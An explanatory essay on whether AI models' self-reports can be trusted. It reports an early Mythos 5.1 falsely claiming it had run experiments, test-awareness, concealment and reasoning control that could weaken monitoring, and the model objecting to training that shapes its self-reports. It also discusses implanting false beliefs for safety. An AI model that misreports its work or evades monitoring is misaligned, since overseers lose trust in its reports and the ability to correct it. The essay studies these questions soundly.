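Anthropic's assessment of whether Mythos 5.1 is safe draws mostly on evidence other than the model's statements about itself. The company monitored how its staff used the model, tested it in simulated scenarios, reviewed its training data and examined its activations. In one session, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the second of two strategies won decisively, although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words, and its output for that point in the reply described the model as "inventing a narrative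 of having run the experiment".

The transcript alone showed that the claim was false, because the session had no tool for running code. The activations added evidence that the model had represented this internally while writing, which is hard to get from an interview. The descriptions of the activations are also generated text and can be wrong, so a log of what the model did is a better check where one exists.

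Such readings also raise a doubt about interviews. In a simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the same tool's output described the model as treating the conversation like a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. If a model treats an interview as a test, its answers may reflect what it predicts will score well. Anthropic has paired interviews with other measurements, and its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, listed emotion probes alongside self-reports.

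### Is it worth investing in better self-reports?

Yoshida and colleagues argue for asking models about themselves because it takes far fewer resources than running safety benchmarks on every finetuned model. Shenoy and colleagues' results support investing in training, because their adapter gave an investigator a slight advantage even with models trained not to confess. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggests that well-grounded answers could make models more transparent to users, and that introspective ability may grow as models improve.

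Lindsey also gives some reasons not to rely on self-reports. He calls introspective awareness "highly unreliable" in the models he tested and warns that it might make deception easier. A model that can detect its own state well enough to report it might also detect what to leave out. Some evidence suggests that the abilities to report and to conceal could grow together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at following instructions about what to put in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

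Mowshowitz objects more bluntly. He got both of Claude Opus 5's disclaimers without trying to elicit them, and reads them as the model's warnings not to trust its self-reports. Song, Mahowald and Hu's comparison of models with their near-twins also suggests that self-reports are untrustworthy when models haven't been trained to give them. On this view, researchers would do better to improve the tools that read weights and activations directly.

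The arguments for and against funding trained reports mostly concern different uses. Funding them can be worthwhile when a developer wants leads, because researchers can create models with known changes and measure how often the descriptions are right. It is much harder to justify when the developer wants to show that nothing is wrong, because that depends on the model's denials. In the worked example, altered models would have to admit 91% of alterations for a denial to lower the chance that a model has been altered from 10% to 1%. Nothing researchers have measured for facts, including the Imprint Reader's descriptions, comes close to this rate.

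### Implanting false beliefs for safety

Some developers may want a model to hold certain false beliefs. They could use SDF to replace the details of a dangerous procedure with plausible errors, which would make the model less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. They could also use it to convince a model that someone is watching everything it does, which might make it behave better when no one is watching.

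Both uses make the model's honesty less useful to an overseer. A model that sincerely believes a false procedure will state it with no sign of deception. To an overseer, that wrong answer will look like successful unlearning, but the true procedure may still be in the weights, as the true law of gravity seemed to be after SDF. A developer would have to test for the original knowledge separately and keep a record of every implanted belief, so that nobody later mistakes an implanted belief for independent evidence.

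The model also has less reason to trust the developer. If its training data includes papers on SDF, it can infer that some of its beliefs about its own situation may be false. It might then doubt true statements too, such as an assurance that a conversation is not a test. The developer can't reliably undo an implant by admitting to it, since disclosure only slightly weakened the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

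In interviews, Mythos 5.1 accepted monitoring and further training but objected to covert steering of its values and to being trained to deceive. It said most consistently that it would not consent to training that shapes its self-reports. These objections are also self-reports, and they concern values and honesty more than plain facts. But they fit Anthropic's stated wish for Claude to be well informed about its situation. A false belief that someone is always watching would conflict with that wish.

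Developers could limit the damage by implanting false beliefs only in research copies that they never release. They could tell a released model which topics may contain deliberate errors without saying what the errors are. That would preserve some trust but would probably make the implants slightly weaker.
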